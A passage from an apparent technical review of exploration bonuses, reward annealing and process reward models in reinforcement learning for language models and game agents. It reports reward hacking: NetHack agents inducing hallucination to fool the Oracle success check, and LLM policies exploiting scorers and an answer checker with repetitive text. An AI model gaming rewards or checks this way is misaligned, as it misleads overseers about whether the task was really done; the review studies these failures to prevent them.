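Annealing may also come too late. PURE's runs with summed step scores collapsed at step 25, and the ScalePRM policies without format rules exploited two of the scorers within 50 to 100 steps. With a linear schedule over 500 steps, β is still 95 percent of its starting value at step 25 and 80 percent at step 100. To halve β by step 25, the schedule would have to end at step 50, which would leave the policy little time to learn from the bonus.

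Experiments have not settled how well annealing works with language model critics. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) compares schedules for auxiliary reasoning rewards in a model that answers questions using retrieved documents. Linear annealing did worst, with an average loss of 2.35 points in exact-match accuracy, probably because the extra rewards faded too early. The paper's own decaying schedule was best or second best on every dataset. This suggests that the shape of the schedule matters. But the rewards were still useful when linear annealing reduced them, so the comparison doesn't show whether a schedule could prevent a training failure that a constant bonus would cause.

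*Self-Credit* (2026) anneals a penalty instead. Its agent searches for information over many turns, and training penalizes repeated failed searches heavily at first, to stabilize the agent's behavior, and less heavily later, to allow more exploration. Exploration bonuses usually do the opposite, encouraging exploration most at the start. A penalty for failure can discourage exploration, so reducing it may help an agent that has learned the basics try something new.

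## When the bonus and the task disagree, and how to anchor training to the task

Annealing can remove the bonus by the end of training, but while β is above zero, the policy with the highest total reward may not earn the most task reward. Suppose path A has a task reward of 1 and a bonus of 0.2, while path B has no task reward and a bonus of 3. Path A is worth 1 + 0.2β and path B is worth 3β, so B is worth more once β exceeds about 0.36. The agent learns to take A at β = 0.3, but at β = 0.4 it learns to take B and earns no task reward.

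The same comparison gives a general limit. Let J_ext and J_int be a policy's average task return and average bonus return. Let π* be the policy with the highest J_ext, and π_β the policy with the highest J_ext + β·J_int. Since π_β does at least as well as π* on the combined total,

J_ext(π*) − J_ext(π_β) ≤ β · [J_int(π_β) − J_int(π*)]

The loss in task return is therefore at most β times the extra bonus. If the bonuses in an episode always total between 0 and 1, and a correct answer earns 1, then a β of 0.05 can lower accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. If the bonuses can add up without limit, no positive β guarantees such a bound.

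*BoT-GRPO* (2026), which trains language models to write web components and solve competition mathematics, follows similar rules. Its rewards are bounded and correlate with task success, and the score for the whole answer outweighs the local scores. In mathematics, once a step is marked incorrect, every later step scores zero, so the policy earns no reward for reasoning well from a mistake.

The limit applies to the best policy for the combined reward, and training may not find that policy. The success rate of Wang's household agents collapsed because normalization had cancelled β, whereas the limit would have allowed a loss of at most a couple of percentage points.

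### Bonuses in games that do not need them

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong et al., 2022) shows the conflict in a small grid world. The agent sees only a 5 × 5 patch around itself and receives a reward of +1 for every time step it spends at a goal near the top of the map. Red dots appear in a corridor at the bottom, at random positions that change every episode, so random network distillation keeps giving a bonus there. Over five runs, agents with this bonus did worse on average than agents trained on the task reward alone.

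The random placement kept the bonus from fading, so the conflict never went away. With a frozen language model critic, such a conflict could also last throughout training.

Chen and colleagues then trained agents on 61 Atari games with and without random network distillation, using the same bonus weight for every game. The estimated probability that an agent with the bonus would outscore one without it was 0.49 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). The bonus helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, and hurt in James Bond, where they are not. They cite a 2019 benchmark study by Ali Taïga and colleagues that also found no consistent advantage for exploration bonuses over simple random exploration in Atari games.

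Choosing β separately for each game did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried several weights on a selection of games, and no rule for setting the weight worked in all of them. Making the bonus about as large as the task reward improved results in James Bond and worsened them in Yars' Revenge. In James Bond, agents did better when the bonus outweighed the task reward than when the task reward was far larger, even though the game is easy to explore and would seem to need only a small bonus.

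Giving the task reward more weight can worsen performance on the task itself. Klissarov and colleagues trained Motif agents on the NetHack game score plus a bonus from a language model, and the agents scored highest when the two weights were about equal. As the weight on the game score rose further, scores tended to fall until they matched those of an agent trained without the bonus.

### Requiring the same task return

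Chen and colleagues replace the search for a good β with a constraint. Among the policies that earn as much task reward as possible, they look for the one with the highest combined reward:

maximize J_ext(π) + β·J_int(π), subject to J_ext(π) = max J_ext

Nobody knows the maximum on the right in advance. They therefore train a second policy on the task reward alone and use its return as an estimate. If π_mix is the policy that also receives the bonus and π_task is the one that does not, the problem becomes

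min over α ≥ 0, max over π_mix, min over π_task of
J_ext(π_mix) + β·J_int(π_mix) + α·[J_ext(π_mix) − J_ext(π_task)]

The multiplier α sets how heavily π_mix is penalized for earning less task reward than π_task. Training updates π_mix to increase the expression and π_task to decrease it, which π_task can do only by earning more task reward. Collecting the terms for π_mix gives its training reward, (1 + α)·r_ext + β·r_int. In the example with two paths and β = 1, path B yields 3 and path A yields 1.2 + α, so the agent returns to A once α exceeds 1.8.

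During training, the method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), raises α when π_mix earns less task reward than π_task and lowers it when π_mix earns more. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each learns from what the other collected, so π_task can benefit from a reward the agent found only because of the bonus. One policy's experience gives a good estimate of the other's return only if the two behave similarly, so EIPO uses PPO's clipping to discourage them from diverging.

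In the grid world, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, while the agent was exploring, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the goal. On the Atari games, EIPO outscored training on the task reward alone with a probability of 0.65. Some of that gain comes from normalizing the task reward, which helped slightly by itself. But another method that kept two policies similar without imposing the constraint showed no comparable gain, so the constraint seems to matter.

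EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of outscoring a version with linear annealing. In most games α rose over time, reducing the bonus's influence much as an annealing schedule would, but in some it fell. In Carnival, the score jumped near the end of training just as α dropped and the bonus gained influence. A schedule that only lowers the bonus would have prevented that increase in influence.

EIPO helps mainly by keeping the bonus from hurting performance. In the games where random network distillation already beat the task reward alone, EIPO's average normalized score was 436, compared with 427 for the same bonus without the constraint. The confidence intervals ran from roughly 100 to over 850, so the two scores are indistinguishable. Gains were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues switched to a curiosity bonus based on prediction error.

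The constraint is weaker when π_task performs worse. If π_task has not found any task reward, π_mix can satisfy the constraint without finding any either. Chen and colleagues suggest that EIPO could also balance other shaping rewards, but their experiments use exploration bonuses. Applying EIPO to a language model would require training a second policy, or at least a second set of output layers, which takes a lot of compute when the policy has billions of parameters.

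### Hallucinating the Oracle

EIPO protects the task reward, which is useful only if that reward measures the right thing. The reward in NetHack's Oracle task did not measure the right thing. An agent earns nothing until it reaches the Oracle, more than five levels down in one branch of the dungeon, and then earns 50 points. Agents trained on this reward alone made no progress, and random network distillation did not help.

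Motif's agents appeared to find her in about 30 percent of attempts, but when Klissarov and colleagues watched them play, the agents almost never left the first level. They had learned the following routine:

1. Survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appears. Its body contains a hallucinogen.
2. Kill the mold and eat the corpse, which makes the agent hallucinate.
3. Find another monster and refrain from attacking it, even if it attacks.
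4. Survive until the hallucination makes the monster look like the Oracle.

The success check uses the neighboring character's appearance to the player, so it counted the hallucinated Oracle as the real one and ended the task.

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that lead to acceptable behavior separately lead to bad behavior together. Agents trained on the bonus alone played much as people do. They killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer than agents trained on the game score, which rushed into the dungeon before they were strong enough. The last part of the routine, standing peacefully beside a monster while hallucinating, raises an agent's return only because of the task reward.

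The bonus probably gave the agent the experience it needed to find the trick. The messages that scored highest under it include reports of kills and prompts such as "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" An agent rewarded for surviving, fighting and finding corpses has a good chance of discovering what a yellow mold does. The agent trained only on the task reward never went through the right sequence of events, so it had no chance to learn the trick. Still, the task reward was not entirely harmless on its own, because it contained the loophole and a more capable agent might have found it without a bonus.

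A smaller β would not obviously have helped. The task reward already had a weight of 10, and the bonus had a weight of 0.1. A message scoring one standard deviation above the mean added 0.1, whereas finding the Oracle added 500, the same as 5,000 such messages. The agent was pursuing the task reward, and the bonus had made the agent capable enough to earn that reward in an unintended way. This policy would have satisfied EIPO's constraint, because it earned far more task reward than a policy trained without the bonus.

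Two changes did alter the outcome. Klissarov and colleagues modified the check so that success did not count while the agent was hallucinating. Motif's agents still solved the task, though less often. In another run, they kept the faulty check and reworded the prompt that the language model used to compare messages. The new wording meant nearly the same thing, but the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle. The two prompts gave similar results on the game score, so a small rewording that has little effect on one task may change the agent's whole strategy in another.

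In NetHack, training on the bonus led to better behavior than training on the game score in at least one respect. Players start with a pet, and killing it raises the score. Anchoring the agent more firmly to the score would have led it to kill its pet more often. Agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 33.4 percent for agents trained on the bonus, although the second figure varied widely between runs.

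### A higher score and less overlap

It is harder to tell whether anything went wrong in the summarization experiment by Cao and colleagues. The task reward came from a model trained on 92,000 human comparisons of summaries, and its scores matched the human preference in 76 percent of validation pairs. Their second measure was ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person.

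| Training | Preference score | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 2.34 | 34.78 |
| PPO on the task reward | 3.25 | 30.81 |
| PPO on the task reward and bonuses (RELC) | 3.88 | 29.32 |

The preference score went up, so the bonus did not compete with the task reward here. But the preference score may no longer have been tracking quality at that point. In reward hacking, the reward usually rises while an independent measure of quality falls.

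However, most of the fall in ROUGE-1 happened before the bonus was added. With the task reward alone, ROUGE-1 fell about 4.4 points for each point of preference score gained. Adding the bonus lowered it a further 2.4 points for each point gained. If the decline is a sign of a problem, the problem lies more with the task reward than with GPT-3.5's comments.

Cao and colleagues consider ROUGE unreliable and cite earlier work in which preference scores agreed better with human judgment. A good summary can use different words from the reference. Human raters also preferred RELC's summaries, most clearly for factual accuracy, so real improvement is the more likely explanation. Longer training against the same preference model could still go wrong.

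### Paying for reasoning only when the answer is right

In programming and mathematics, a test or a known answer can supply a task reward that is harder to fool than a preference model. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, use it as a gate. Their policy writes out its reasoning and then a program. The reward has three parts:

R = R_format + R_outcome + [R_outcome = 1] · R_reasoning

R_format is 1 if the output has the required structure. R_outcome is 1 if the program passes every test. R_reasoning is a reward model's score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning as a whole. The bracket makes this score count only when the program is correct.

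| Output, correctly formatted | Plain sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Failed program, reasoning scored 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Failed program, reasoning scored 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Correct program, reasoning scored 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Correct program, reasoning scored 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Even under the plain sum, a correct program never ranks below a failed one. The risk is in groups where every program fails, which would be common on hard problems. Only the reasoning scores differ there, so GRPO would train the policy solely to raise the reward model's score. With the gate, all the failures get the same reward and the group has no effect.

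To train the reward model, Fan and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write reasoning for a problem, then improve it and damage it in specific ways, such as inserting a factual error or leaving out a logical step. The reward model learned to rank the versions. On a test of 219 pairs of real reasoning texts, it chose the better one 62.6 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The test is difficult, since GPT-4 Turbo scored only 63.7 percent, but the reward model is still a weak judge.

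The gated reasoning score still helped. Averaged over several programming benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model scored 50.4 percent before training, 54.9 percent after training on format and test results, and 58.5 percent with the gated reasoning score added. A policy can learn something from a judge that is often wrong if the judge only ranks programs that already work. The gated score also lets GRPO learn from groups in which every program is correct.

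The drawback is that the bonus disappears where the task reward is rarest. A policy that fails every attempt at a problem gets no credit for reasoning well in any of them, although bonuses were invented for this situation. The results on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, are consistent with this. The reasoning score raised accuracy from 58.5 to 68.3 percent on easy problems and from 15.1 to 20.8 percent on medium ones, but accuracy on hard problems stayed at 9.7 percent.

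The gate also doesn't completely remove the conflict between the two rewards. If we ignore the format reward, a policy that succeeds with probability p and averages a reasoning score of q on its successes earns p(1 + q). A policy with p = 0.60 and q = 0.5 earns 0.90, while one with p = 0.50 and q = 0.9 earns 0.95 despite solving fewer problems. A smaller weight on the reasoning score would reduce this advantage, as it would for any bounded bonus.

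Passing the tests also doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. Fan and colleagues found programs that passed despite flawed reasoning, and well-reasoned programs that failed because of a missing import. The gate leaves the flawed programs that passed eligible for a bonus and withholds it from the well-reasoned ones that failed.

### Known answers for a tenth of the problems

A gate needs a test or an answer for every problem. In PURE's mixed setting, Cheng and colleagues supplied answers for only a tenth of them, chosen at random. These are the averages on five benchmarks, in percent:

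| Policy | Step scores only | Known answers for all problems | Step scores, known answers for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Cheng and colleagues list the second model's average with only step scores as 49.3, but its five benchmark results average 48.3, so the improvement to 53.3 is 5.0 points rather than 4.0. Nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent because the model solved nine more problems. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. The other two models gained 2 and 3 points without such a jump, which is probably closer to what to expect from the method.

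The stability of these runs is more surprising than their accuracy. When only a tenth of the problems have known answers, the average task reward falls to a tenth, which has the same effect on the best policy as making β ten times larger. Suppose an empty reply gets a process reward of 0.9, while honest solutions average 0.5 and are right 80 percent of the time. The task reward would add only 0.08 to the honest solutions, averaged over all problems, so they would earn 0.58 while the empty reply would still earn 0.9.

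With numbers like these, the exploit would still earn the higher reward. Yet the mixed runs did not collapse, unlike the runs trained on step scores alone. Perhaps the known answers kept the policy writing complete solutions, so it rarely sampled an empty one. If so, the anchor made the exploit harder to find but did not remove the incentive to use it, and the policy might still find it in a longer run or with a larger bonus.

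Cheng and colleagues tried a larger bonus by doubling the process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B in the mixed setting, and training collapsed at step 365 through a new exploit. Up to step 360, long and repetitive solutions were always wrong, so they did no damage. At step 361, the answer checker accepted some of them. Within five updates, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply, and the policy was filling its outputs with repeated text.

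The checker scored only the final answer, and the process reward model's training data did not include endless repetition, so neither penalized these solutions. Cheng and colleagues then measured repetition directly and gave no task reward to solutions that exceeded a threshold. This helped little because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the measure did not detect.

This collapse resembles the one in NetHack more than the earlier "Thank you." replies, because the policy had got past the anchor itself. The experiment doesn't show how much the doubled bonus contributed, since a checker that accepts repetitive solutions could in principle cause the same trouble without a bonus. The whole decline took about 2,500 samples, or about five steps at 512 solutions per step, so someone who inspected outputs every 50 steps, as often as Cheng and colleagues saved their model, could have missed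 it entirely.

### A scorer in place of the answers

All these methods assume that the task reward is the safer of the two. The strongest evidence against that comes from Rahman and colleagues, whose best scorer used no known answers and still produced a better policy than verifiable rewards did:

| Benchmark | Verifiable rewards (%) | Scorer with written reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.7 | 85.4 |
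| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 59.1 | 66.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.0 | 42.7 |
| Minerva Math | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 47.4 |

The improvement appears on every benchmark, although on each AIME set it amounts to a single problem. A scorer can provide information that an answer key lacks. For example, a scorer that evaluates the steps may reject a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, which the key would give full marks. The policy was also in effect learning from larger models, since the scorer was twice its size and the model that labeled the scorer's training data was larger still.

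The policy was rewarded only for the scorer's final verdict, so this result is not evidence for step-by-step bonuses. The verdict also replaced the task reward, so there was no second reward for it to conflict with.

The quality of the scorer also made a large difference. On the three benchmarks that Rahman and colleagues followed during training, the policy reached 41.1 percent with a scorer that gave written reasons, 34.0 percent with one that labeled steps without giving reasons, and 33.5 percent with one that gave only a verdict. All three scorers came from the same base model and the same set of solutions, but the last two did worse than verifiable rewards, which reached 38 percent. On the six benchmarks in the table, however, the scorer without written reasons averaged 44.1 percent, about level with verifiable rewards.

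In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues conclude that step scores are often better than whole-solution scores for choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. Outcome rewards can work better there, and step scores are noisier and can lead to severe reward hacking.

Results from mathematics may not transfer to other subjects either. *The Imitation Game* (2026) trains models on reasoning problems, many of them not mathematical, generated from computer programs. It compares two established process reward models as sources of reward and notes that both were trained only on mathematics, which limits how useful their scores are on other tasks. Its own denser reward uses no learned scorer and instead gives partial credit based on the steps of the program behind each problem.

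### When the task reward teaches the wrong lesson

Removing the bonus also has risks, because a policy can exploit a sparse task reward. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) generated puzzles in which the prices of dishes depend on one another through a chain of equations. The policy has to work out one price. In half the puzzles, a missing equation makes this impossible, and the correct answer is "Unknown."

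Three small Qwen models trained with GRPO, and rewarded only for the final answer, all ended up at exactly 50 percent accuracy. They answered "Unknown" every time, which was right for every impossible puzzle and wrong for every solvable one. The chains were 5 to 14 equations long, so the models very rarely found a correct price at the start. In nearly every group of attempts at a solvable puzzle, every attempt failed, so the advantages were zero, while "Unknown" kept earning a reward on the impossible puzzles.

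A bonus for correct steps is one answer to this, but it carries all the risks described so far. Liu and colleagues instead place a correct worked solution in every group, as if the policy had written it. In a group of eight where the other seven attempts fail, the worked solution gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. The update makes the worked solution's steps more likely, as supervised training would. Because GRPO scores each solution relative to its group, this effect weakens as the policy's own attempts start to succeed.

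With this change, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 99.3 percent of the puzzles. The other two improved less, to 65.7 and 60.6 percent. Starting with easier puzzles also worked for two of the three models but failed completely for the smallest. It raised one of the two from 50.0 to 94.1 percent without any worked solutions.

The method adds no bonus for the policy to exploit, and it still provides a signal when every attempt fails. However, it requires full solutions, not just final answers. Liu and colleagues could write out a solution for every training puzzle because they had generated the puzzles from graphs whose structure they knew.
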